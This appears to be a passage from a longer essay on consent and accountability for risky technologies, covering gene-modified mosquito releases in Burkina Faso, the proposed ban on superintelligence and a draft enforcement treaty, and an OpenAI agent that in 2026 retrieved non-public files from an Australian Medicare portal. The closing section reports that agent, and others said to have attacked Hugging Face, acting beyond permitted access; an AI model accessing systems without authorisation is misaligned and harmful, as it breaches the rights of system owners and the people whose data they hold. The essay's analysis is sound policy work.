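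So the claim holds for decisions that later members can undo, such as how to divide the votes, who manages the project and what members pay. Intelsat changed all of these, and its founders could fairly say that they had acted provisionally and changed only the institution. But consent implies that people could have refused, so later approval of a decision that nobody can undo would not count as consent. The founders of a project that made such a decision would have to rely on output legitimacy instead.

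A better founding agreement would tie renegotiation to the technology as well as to a date. Intelsat's conference opened about four and a half years after the founders signed, and AGI might arrive sooner than that. The members could promise to reopen the terms, and admit new members to the talks, before training any system above an agreed level of capability. Somebody other than the founders would have to judge when the project had reached that level, since the founders would be tempted to deny it. The UN panel could perhaps do this if the project let the panel's experts test its models. Even then, governments would speak for their countries in the talks, and many of those governments are undemocratic. This is one reason some people propose a global citizens' assembly instead.

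## Community consent to genetically modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso

When governments set up an international project, they agree to it on behalf of everyone they govern. In Burkina Faso, researchers who wanted to release genetically modified mosquitoes in a village promised to go ahead only if the village agreed. The release was meant as an early step towards a much more powerful technology, the gene drive. *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, 2021) puts the country's malaria deaths at about 14,000 a year, and bed nets and insecticides have not brought the disease close to elimination.

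### What a gene drive does

An animal normally passes a given gene variant to about half of its offspring. With a gene drive the proportion is close to 100 per cent, as *Articulating ethical principles guiding Target Malaria's engagement strategy* explains, so a trait can spread even if it does not benefit the animals that carry it. In the usual laboratory version, the inserted DNA contains instructions for an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome at the same place. The cell repairs the cut by copying the inserted DNA into the gap. A mosquito that inherited the drive from one parent then passes it on as if it had inherited it from both.

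A simplified calculation shows roughly how fast the drive can spread. If the copying never fails, the drive does its carriers no harm, and mosquitoes mate at random, a mosquito lacks the drive only if both its parents lacked it. The share without the drive is therefore squared in each generation. If 1 per cent of mosquitoes carry the drive at the start, the share without it after eight generations is 0.99^256, or about 8 per cent. An ordinary gene that gave no advantage would stay rare.

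The gene drive intended for malaria does harm the mosquitoes that inherit it, because its purpose is to shrink their population. It disrupts a gene called doublesex, and as it spreads, more and more females cannot produce eggs. News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that whole populations have collapsed in laboratory cages. Nobody has released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild.

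If somebody did, the insects could carry the drive into countries that had never agreed to it, and Dialogue Earth's *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix* warns that nobody could recall the altered genes. The spread would be slower than the calculation suggests, since mosquitoes in one district seldom mate with those in another. *Driving towards ecotechnologies* cites models in which a single release takes more than a decade to affect a mid-sized African country. To eliminate malaria, governments would have to coordinate many releases, and every country with the mosquito would probably need to approve. Neighbours would therefore have some time to object, but they could not keep the insects out.

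### Why individual consent does not fit

In a drug trial, researchers explain the risks to each person and leave out anyone who refuses. They cannot leave out one resident when they release mosquitoes into a village. If every resident had to agree, one person could block the release for everyone else, including people who wanted the research because their children keep catching malaria, but there would be little point in asking residents if their refusals made no difference.

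*Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* notes that much of the literature calls for a decision by the community, but researchers often have no specific guidance on how a community should decide or who should speak for it. The World Health Organization calls such a decision "community authorization", according to *Procedural legitimacy* (Sykes, Bigirwenkya and colleagues, 2024). Researchers still need individual consent for anything they do to one person or household. For example, they must ask before they enter a bedroom to collect mosquitoes, and the occupant can say no.

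### The 2019 release in Bana

Target Malaria is a non-profit research consortium, partly funded by the Gates Foundation, that has worked with scientists in Burkina Faso since 2012. It planned to test sterile males first, then fertile males that father almost only sons, and finally mosquitoes with a gene drive. The first two types carry no gene drive. Male mosquitoes do not bite, so they cannot transmit malaria.

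The project's partner, a health research institute in the city of Bobo-Dioulasso, imported eggs of the sterile strain in 2016. It chose Bana, a village of about 759 people in 130 family compounds, as the release site. Its staff first studied how the village made decisions, through 35 long interviews and 15 group discussions. They worked with villagers to agree on a glossary for ideas that had no word in the local language, and explained the plan with pictures and a play. At critical periods they held weekly meetings.

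The researchers used this study to draw up a list of people who might speak for Bana. They checked the list with women, young people and ethnic minorities, then put it to a meeting of the whole village. The chief, a councillor and two officers of the village development council signed the agreement as representatives in 2018. The form was a compromise, because villagers valued a person's spoken word but the researchers needed a written record.

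In 2017, before asking for signatures, the project audited its own work. Two of the three auditors belonged to the project and the third was an outside expert. They found that the project had not fully analysed how power relations might affect the decision. They also found that people in Bana understood the plan well, but that people understood it less in Souroukoudingan, a second village where the project worked, and at the regional and national levels. Later checks reported improvement.

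Early in 2019 the institute surveyed Bana's households again. Of 148 people who answered, 143 agreed to the research, and 138 thought the modified mosquitoes were harmless. Only 76 of 126 could describe the release and explain that the males would leave no offspring. (The paper gives this as 56 per cent, but the fraction comes to 60.) The interviewers asked for the head of each household, usually its oldest member, so the results are weaker evidence of what everyone else thought. The institute that ran the survey also wanted to release the mosquitoes, so some people may have given the answer they thought the interviewers wanted.

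The researchers needed other permissions besides the village's agreement. The National Biosafety Agency authorised the release of up to 10,000 mosquitoes on 10 August 2018, and an ethics committee approved it on 9 January 2019 (*Mark-release-recapture experiment in Burkina Faso demonstrates reduced fitness and dispersal* gives both dates). The agency also held its own consultation in Bana and Souroukoudingan, and told the project not to interfere, as Kabore-Zoungrana recounts in *Consulting affected communities as part of the regulatory process*. On 1 July 2019 the researchers released about 6,400 sterile males, along with about 8,500 unmodified mosquitoes for comparison, to learn how long the males lived and how far they flew. They had told the village not to expect any reduction in malaria.

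The village of Bana could have refused the release, and the researchers had explained this right. The project's policy was to do nothing without the agreement of the people directly affected, so a refusal should have kept the mosquitoes out. But this protection depended on the project following its own policy. Sykes and colleagues point out that existing regulations put duties on governments and do not set out how a community decides. A single villager who objected could have kept the mosquito collectors out of her house but could not have stopped the release. Pare Toe and colleagues say that nobody asked for an individual right to stop it, and that in Bana the group's decision normally came before the individual's.

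### A second release, and the government's intervention

In 2020 the project began to review its method, partly because outside observers questioned whether the signatories had the right to decide for the village. The researchers had also spent more than five years building trust in Bana, and could not do the same in dozens of villages. Target Malaria's *Our community agreement model* (2023) lists thirteen commitments, including agreeing with each community on who belongs to it, taking account of dissenters, and reconsidering whether an earlier decision still holds. Each village decides on the project's work there, whether that is releasing mosquitoes or, in villages near a release, only monitoring them.

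The next release was in Souroukoudingan. The biosafety agency authorised it on 11 July 2025, and the environmental agency gave a favourable opinion four days later. An ethics committee also approved it, and Target Malaria says the field-site villages agreed. On 11 August the researchers released about 16,000 of the males that father almost only sons. These again had no gene drive, but they were fertile, so the modification could last longer and spread further than in 2019.

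Police raided the institute on 18 August. Officers searched everyone in case researchers had "mosquitoes in their pockets", according to minutes of a later meeting with the science minister quoted in *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025). On 22 August the ministry announced that it had ended all the project's activities in the country. The institute's scientists killed the mosquitoes in their laboratory, and the government sent a team to spray Souroukoudingan with insecticide.

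The government's announcement offered no clear explanation, as Patinvoh (2025) noted in *Burkina*. The government later cited a lack of public support and concerns about the research, according to Kupferschmidt, who also describes a disinformation campaign against the project. UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* lists the reasons as biosafety risks, limited impact and "scientific sovereignty". The project replied that it had followed national law since 2012 and remained ready to cooperate.

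A village can welcome an experiment that most of the country dislikes, so the villages' agreement does not rule out a lack of public support. The government was also entitled to stop the experiment, because the villages' consent did not oblige anyone to carry it out. But it owed the researchers and villagers a reason they could examine. Its agencies had approved the release only weeks earlier, and nobody has published new evidence of danger that would explain the change.

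In Bovens's terms, the project had to answer to a forum that could impose heavy consequences and did so within a week of the release. The government was much harder to hold to account. Its leader, Captain Ibrahim Traoré, took power in a coup in 2022, so voters could not punish him for wrongly allowing the project or wrongly stopping it.

Work has continued in Uganda, where scientists are studying the same type of fertile male in a closed laboratory. But *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025) reports that the events in Burkina Faso disrupted their plans. The project team hopes to hold field trials of a gene drive in an African country by 2030. Ali Tapsoba, a spokesperson for a coalition in Burkina Faso that monitors biotechnology, wants a moratorium on such research.

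### The international rule of 2018

In November 2018, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every state has joined, adopted decision 14/19, which addresses gene drives. Campaigners had asked for a moratorium on releases. The decision instead calls on governments to consider releasing gene-drive organisms only when the risks of the particular case have been assessed and measures are in place to limit them. A third condition concerns free, prior and informed consent, a standard from the law of indigenous peoples' rights. It means that people agree without pressure, before a project starts, and with the relevant facts.

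The wording of that condition gives governments wide discretion. It applies "where appropriate" and "in accordance with national circumstances and legislation". It covers indigenous peoples and local communities that the release might affect, and allows their "approval and involvement" as an alternative to consent. The agreement need only be "sought or obtained" (quoted in Intellectual Property Watch, 2018), so on a literal reading a government could ask a community, receive a refusal and still satisfy the condition. An earlier paragraph only notes experts' view that such consent "might be warranted" (reproduced by InforMEA).

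GMWatch, a campaigning website, nevertheless wrote that governments "must seek the approval" of affected communities before any release. Campaigners wanted that requirement, but governments agreed to something weaker. Their decision also didn't cover the 2019 and 2025 releases, because those mosquitoes had no gene drive. The forum for Indigenous groups at the convention's meetings has again asked governments to respect free, prior and informed consent in synthetic biology (IIFB, 2026).

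### Consent or authorisation?

Defenders of community agreement say it is the right form of consent when people share an exposure, because a village has to give one answer. Bana's representatives gave theirs after years of discussion. Inaction also harms people, and Think Global Health complains that campaigners describe the risks of gene drives vividly but say little about the risks of doing nothing.

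Critics say the project persuaded people and called the result consent. GMWatch's 2018 claim that nobody had consulted the villagers is hard to believe given the meetings, the surveys and the signed form. A more serious worry is that the organisation that wanted the village to agree also taught people about the technology, chose how they would decide, and judged when they were ready to be asked. With that much control, it could have kept explaining until people agreed. Pare Toe and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that who sets the criteria matters as much as who checks them.

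Nobody can give informed consent without an explanation, so explaining a plan is not in itself suspicious, even when the people explaining it also recommend it, as surgeons usually do with operations. Consent should be judged by whether people could hear from opponents and refuse without losing anything. The biosafety agency's separate consultation helped with this. The best evidence would be a village that refused and the researchers then leaving, but Bana agreed, so its case cannot show whether they would have left.

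The critics have a stronger case about neighbouring countries. Burkina Faso borders six states, and a gene drive released there could eventually reach all of them. Under the project's model, only the communities where a release takes place decide on it. That was reasonable for sterile males that would die within weeks, but it would leave out most of the people a gene drive affects. Sykes and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled what communities abroad should be told or asked, and suggest that the African Union and regional bodies take up the question. They decided not to write a model for gene drives until more of this was known.

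Between the village of Bana and the researchers, the agreement was consent in the ordinary sense, because the researchers had no right to release mosquitoes there without the village's permission and the village could refuse. States also consent as groups when they ratify treaties. But a villager who objected had not consented. If she was bound by the decision, it was because her representatives had the right to decide for the village, and whether they had that right is a question of legitimacy. "Authorisation" describes her position more accurately than "consent" does. The experts whom the project consulted similarly preferred to speak of community "agreement".

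The project kept the existing concept of consent and built a new institution for collecting a village's answer. Saying that everyone in Bana had consented would replace that concept, and a gene drive would make it more tempting to say so. No village could authorise a release on behalf of people in Mali or Ghana. Their governments might authorise one jointly by treaty, but millions of people would then live with a change that they had no chance to refuse and that no later government could reverse with insecticide. Campaigners against superintelligence have raised the same problem on behalf of all humanity.

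## Humanity's consent and the proposed ban on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. In the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, they ask for a prohibition "not lifted before there is" both broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

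The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* also lists five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders. The institute later counted 71,390 signatures, or about one for every 112,000 people alive. Support from people who agree on little else shows that the worry is widespread, but it does not give the signatories the right to decide for everyone else.

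The Future of Life Institute complained in its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that companies were proceeding without "broad public consent". The statement itself requires only public buy-in, which is easier to obtain. The public can buy into a plan even if millions of people object, but those people have not consented to it.

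The statement doesn't specify whose buy-in counts. China and India contain more than a third of the world's people, so a worldwide majority could favour lifting the ban even if majorities in most countries opposed it. Counting countries equally would give a small island the same weight as India. The statement also doesn't specify how to measure buy-in, how much of it would be "strong", or who would certify that both conditions had been met. Such varied signatories probably wouldn't have agreed to a more detailed text, but whoever settled these details would largely control whether the ban ended. Governments could also keep the ban after both conditions were met, because the signatories only said that it should not end sooner.

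Scientific consensus would be easier to establish than public buy-in. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could report on safety, much as expert panels do for the ozone treaty, but no comparable body exists to report on what humanity wants.

### A draft treaty led by two countries

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has produced a detailed plan for a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty open to every state but led by the United States and China. These two countries would be the only initial members of an Executive Council, which would set policy, approve inspections and oversee a technical body. The Council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

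The treaty would limit training, the process in which computers adjust an AI model's internal numbers until it performs well. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. Some developers had already exceeded the upper limit by 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

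Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running constantly at full speed would take about two years to reach the upper limit. A developer therefore could not easily train a banned model on a hidden cluster of the permitted size.

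But better methods would soon undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, what now takes 10^24 operations would take 10^22 in a little over four years. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes AI more capable or easier to train, and research into more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on computing alone would fail.

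To check compliance, governments would trace chips through sales records, electricity use and intelligence. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on banned topics and keep track of their jobs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough that such monitoring is conceivable. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. If the Council approved an inspection of a suspected site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

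Under the consensus rule, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites, and the Council could not find either country in violation without that country's agreement. The two countries would rely on their own intelligence agencies to monitor each other. Baruch wanted to deny the great powers such a veto, but this plan gives one to the United States and China, probably because neither would join without it. In Bovens's terms, the other members would be accountable to a forum that was not itself accountable to anyone.

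The two could also amend the treaty by themselves. Other members could recommend changes, but the Council would not have to adopt them. The parties to the ozone protocol have far more say in amending it.

### What could happen to a state outside the treaty

Members would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to states that did not join. They could impose sanctions and visa bans on a state if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to limit the attack to what was necessary, explain it publicly and stop once the threat had ended. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. The others could still attack it if it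 later started a dangerous project.

Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence, citing Article 51 of the UN Charter, because superintelligence built in any country would threaten people worldwide. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction far exceeds the risk governments accept in other fields, such as nuclear power. A ban limited to willing countries would not remove the danger. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

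They cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent for using force. They accept that a precedent shows only that governments can take such action, not that it will work. It doesn't show that the action is lawful either. Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". International lawyers disagree about how far this covers an attack that has not begun, and training an AI model is further from an armed attack than massing troops at a border.

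The threat of force also makes it hard to count a state's decision to join as consent. An unlawful threat would void the agreement. If bombing a data centre would be lawful self-defence, the agreement could stand, but the coalition could then have bombed the data centre without it. The plan therefore has to be justified by necessity, as in the best defence of Resolution 1540.

Scher and colleagues present the treaty as a way of putting the Statement on Superintelligence into practice, but they leave out its second condition, public buy-in. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a long record of solving safety problems and agreed on methods for controlling superintelligence, and once governments could prevent misuse. They accept that the details are open to debate. Under the treaty as drafted, however, the United States and China could end the ban or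 keep it for decades without asking anyone else.

They also accept that governments could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because it may leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This is a good reason to prefer the treaty to an unregulated race, but a weaker reason to give the power to two governments, one of them undemocratic, instead of a broader council.

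### The campaign for a ban in 2026

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, made a similar case in the online magazine Persuasion. He argues that a ban is enforceable because advanced chips depend on very few suppliers and data centres are visible to satellites. He expects this opportunity to disappear, perhaps within a few years, as chips and methods improve. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

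Miotti proposes export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against countries outside the agreement. He says no country has an interest in anyone building a technology that could overpower every government. This argument is close to an appeal to hypothetical consent, since it claims every government would agree if it understood its own interests. But a government might understand the warning and still think the danger is exaggerated, or that its own companies can control what they build. President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, though he meant AI in general.

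The next day, 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States, with no conditions for lifting the ban. The bill covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new department had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the bill but that it had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

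Congress has a much better claim to make this decision for Americans than a two-country council has to make it for the world, because American voters can replace members of Congress. A later Congress could also repeal a "permanent" ban, while the creation of a superintelligence may be impossible to undo. But Congress does not represent people in other countries, and the bill directs the American government to prevent development abroad through measures such as export controls.

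### The argument from imposed risk

Tristan Harris, who campaigns on the social effects of technology, said in a podcast quoted by Daily Maverick that six people were deciding the future of eight billion "without their consent". Casar told reporters that a few billionaires must not develop a technology "that they admit puts countless lives at risk" (Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

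Both remarks rely on the following moral argument. Anyone who builds superintelligence exposes everyone alive to a serious risk of death. It is wrong to expose people to such a risk without their consent, and almost nobody has consented. It is therefore wrong to build superintelligence, and governments may stop people from trying.

Assessments of the risk rest largely on expert judgement, because nobody has built a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10 and 25 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected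 deaths. An AI executive who publicly gives such figures cannot reject the argument on the ground that the risk is negligible, though someone who believes it is negligible can.

The rule about consent is harder to defend. Taken literally, it would give each of eight billion people a veto. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, about eight people would refuse on average, and the chance that nobody refused would be about one in 3,000. The same rule would forbid driving past a pedestrian, flying over a house, or running a power station without the consent of everyone put at risk.

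The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick took this problem seriously in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) because he thought people had strong rights against harm. If killing someone violates their rights, exposing them to a one-in-a-million chance of death may do so too. He could not see how a theory of natural rights could draw a principled line between acceptable and unacceptable risks. He considered allowing risky actions as long as those who caused harm paid for it, but he noted that people would live in fear of some harms even if they expected compensation.

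The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a solution in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, but allows exceptions when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. For example, drivers endanger one another, but even people who never drive rely on ambulances and deliveries. A pedestrian does not have to consent to each passing car, because she benefits from road traffic as a whole.

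Campaigners can reply that superintelligence differs from driving because the risk is catastrophic, avoidable and taken for someone else's benefit. They are right that it is catastrophic. Traffic kills roughly one American in 8,500 each year, so a 10 per cent risk of death is hundreds of times larger. A careless driver can also pay damages and go to prison, but if everybody died, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation or to hold the developers to account.

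It is less clear that any one company can avoid the risk. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is one of the competitors, has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. If he is right, stopping xAI might hardly reduce the danger. But every competitor can make the same excuse, and they could avoid the risk if they all stopped, so the excuse supports a common ban more than it justifies the race.

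The benefits might also reach everyone, for example through new medicines or cheap energy. That possibility alone does not satisfy Hansson's test, which requires the system to be fair to the people exposed to the risk. No current arrangement would oblige the owners of a superintelligence to share what it produces. A company that expects everyone to benefit could support a binding arrangement to share the benefits before it builds a superintelligence.

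These differences justify a narrower rule, under which no company may expose everyone to a large and irreversible risk without approval from a body that has the right to decide for the people exposed. No individual would have a veto. As with the villagers of Bana, people who objected would be bound by the authorisation without having consented. Campaigners who speak of humanity's consent usually seem to want this kind of authorisation.

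The rule also applies to those who would enforce a ban. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war that kills millions of people who have not agreed to that risk either. Scher and colleagues require force to be proportionate, but a single member could decide to use it, and the Council would review the attack only afterwards.

### Whether informed consent is possible

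Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and the author of *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), argues that people could not give informed consent to a superintelligence even if developers asked for it. He reasons that nobody can predict how such a system would behave, so developers could not tell people what they were agreeing to. He concludes that building one would be an unethical experiment on human beings.

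People sometimes consent to the unknown. The first volunteers to take a new drug give valid consent if the doctor explains how little anyone knows about its effects. But researchers have usually tested the drug on animals and start with a small dose, the volunteers can leave the trial, and the danger falls mainly on them. A superintelligence might allow none of these protections, so drug trials support Yampolskiy's conclusion more than they first appear to.

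But his premise about prediction is too broad. A weak chess player cannot predict a champion's moves but can confidently predict that the champion will win. Similarly, if people had good evidence that a superintelligence would remain under control and act in their interests, they might be able to give reasonably informed consent to it without knowing everything it would do. Scientists do not have that evidence now.

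The order of the two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence therefore matters. Public approval would mean much more after scientists agreed that the technology was safe, because before then the public would be approving a risk that nobody could describe well. If Yampolskiy is right that evidence of safety can never exist, the two conditions can never both be met in an informed way, and a permanent ban like the one in the American bill fits his view better.

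### People who would lose the benefits

Some people would be worse off under a ban. A patient with an incurable disease might reasonably accept a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in return for a good chance of a cure. If everyone exposed to superintelligence could veto building it, and everyone who hoped to benefit could veto a ban, no policy would have everyone's consent.

People have a strong claim against others endangering them, and usually a weaker claim to benefits that somebody could produce only by endangering everyone else. The law normally treats the two claims differently. A town does not need the consent of a factory's customers to forbid the factory to release poisonous smoke. A ban on superintelligence therefore does not need the consent of those who would lose the benefits, but governments should still count their loss.

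The loss from a delay could be very large. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would immediately prevent all of those deaths, which is an extreme assumption, a delay of a little over 13 years would result in 800 million deaths, as many as would be expected from a 10 per cent risk of extinction. If it prevented only a quarter of them, the delay would have to last about 53 years to reach the same total. The calculation favours a ban by assuming that waiting removes the risk completely, but it also ignores everyone who would never be born after an extinction. The length of a ban therefore matters, and Scher and colleagues expect that theirs might last for decades.

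Nozick thought that a society sometimes owes compensation to people it restricts for the safety of others. If it forbids a person with epilepsy to drive, it should make up for the disadvantage, because driving is an ordinary activity that most people are allowed to do. He did not extend this to someone who wants to play Russian roulette with other people's lives or use an unusual and dangerous manufacturing process. An AI company that wanted to build superintelligence would probably not qualify either. Researchers who lost their profession, or countries that lost access to ordinary computer chips, would have a stronger claim to compensation. Scher and colleagues partly recognise this. They point to an international centre founded in 1994 that kept Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, and suggest offering member states access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

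### What polls show about public buy-in

Opinion polls are the most obvious evidence of public support. The Future of Life Institute (2025) commissioned an online survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Its report, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, says that 64 per cent wanted an "immediate pause" until advanced AI was proven safe and 73 per cent wanted slow, heavily regulated development. If every respondent answered both questions, at least 37 per cent must have supported both policies, although a pause differs from slow development. The blogger thezvi notes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that only 5 per cent supported the status quo.

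The institute was campaigning for a ban, so there is reason for some caution about the questions it chose. About two-thirds of respondents thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if developed "without proper safeguards". This wording encourages people to agree, because safeguards that failed to prevent such harm would not count as proper.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much the alternatives matter. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, using online panels that people choose to join, and reports a margin of error of 4.2 points. Respondents chose between pairs of policies:

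| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or the ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

The temporary ban would have lasted until research proved more powerful systems safe. Voters preferred it to no regulation by nearly four to one, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by about three to one, so campaigners on either side could truthfully cite a result in their favour. The answers are consistent, since most respondents seem to have ranked mandatory standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show that they could control it. That proposal covered fewer systems than the ban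 did, and respondents did not have to choose between it and another policy.

More recently, Common Dreams reported that Data for Progress, an American polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal and found that over two-thirds agreed with it. The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that fewer people might choose the ban if the poll also offered mandatory standards as an option.

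Even a perfect poll would not be consent. Respondents give an opinion, often after a few seconds' thought, and nobody tells them that their answer will permit anything. They do not choose the question and cannot attach conditions to their answer. A sample of 1,007 people can give a good estimate of what millions of others think, but those millions have not authorised the sample to agree on their behalf. At most, a poll measures legitimacy in the descriptive sense.

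Polls can still help show that buy-in is missing. If most people in repeated, fairly worded surveys opposed building superintelligence, nobody could honestly claim strong public support for it. To show that the statement's second condition had been met, governments would need better evidence from many countries, such as referendums, elections fought on the issue or deliberation by citizens chosen by lot. These three polls covered only the United States, where about 4 per cent of the world's people live.

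## Holding a foreign developer to account: the OpenAI agent in an Australian government system

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website. This was far less serious than a superintelligence killing everyone, which would leave nobody to hold its developer to account. OpenAI was a well-known company, and Australia had a working government, courts and a parliament, so holding the company to account should have been fairly easy.

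### The breach and what followed

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had asked an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline drawn from emails and text messages that the government later released, describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. The agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from a national health institute. It then retrieved non-public files from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. This happened on 18 June in California, early on 19 June in eastern Australia.

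OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). OpenAI did not notice the breach when it happened. It began reviewing its agents' past behaviour after some of them attacked Hugging Face, an American technology company, in July, and had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August.

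On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the problem on 15 September and took the portal offline, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September. He said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

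A parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August, questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened with an apology (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

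Six days later the committee wrote to Albanese, recommending that independent experts be placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by its own agencies, but did not publish the review. It promised a regulator with significant powers to penalise companies, and legislation in 2027. The committee's final report followed later that month, with 46 recommendations. None of them changes current law, as the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) points out.

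### Who could make OpenAI answer

In Bovens's terms, OpenAI was the actor that owed a forum an explanation, since an AI agent has no money to pay a fine and no career to lose. OpenAI had decided on its own authority, as companies normally do with their own software, to run the agent with internet access. But opening the non-public files required permission from Services Australia, which OpenAI did not have. Kwon never disputed that the company had to answer for the breach.

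The committee was the most visible forum, but it could compel very little. Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses and demand documents, but a summons has little practical force against someone overseas, so Altman could safely decline. Either house of parliament can fine a company for contempt, but the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 caps the fine at A$25,000. Information Age reported that OpenAI had said, the week before the hearing, that it was spending more than US$500,000 (A$717,000) a day on reviewing possible incidents involving its agents, so the maximum fine would have covered about 50 minutes of that spending.

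OpenAI probably sent Kwon because it wanted things from Australia. The government had refused to exempt OpenAI and its rival Anthropic from copyright law when they trained models, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. This gave politicians more influence than their formal powers did. But the government was also encouraging the companies to train their models in Australia, which may have made it reluctant to punish them.

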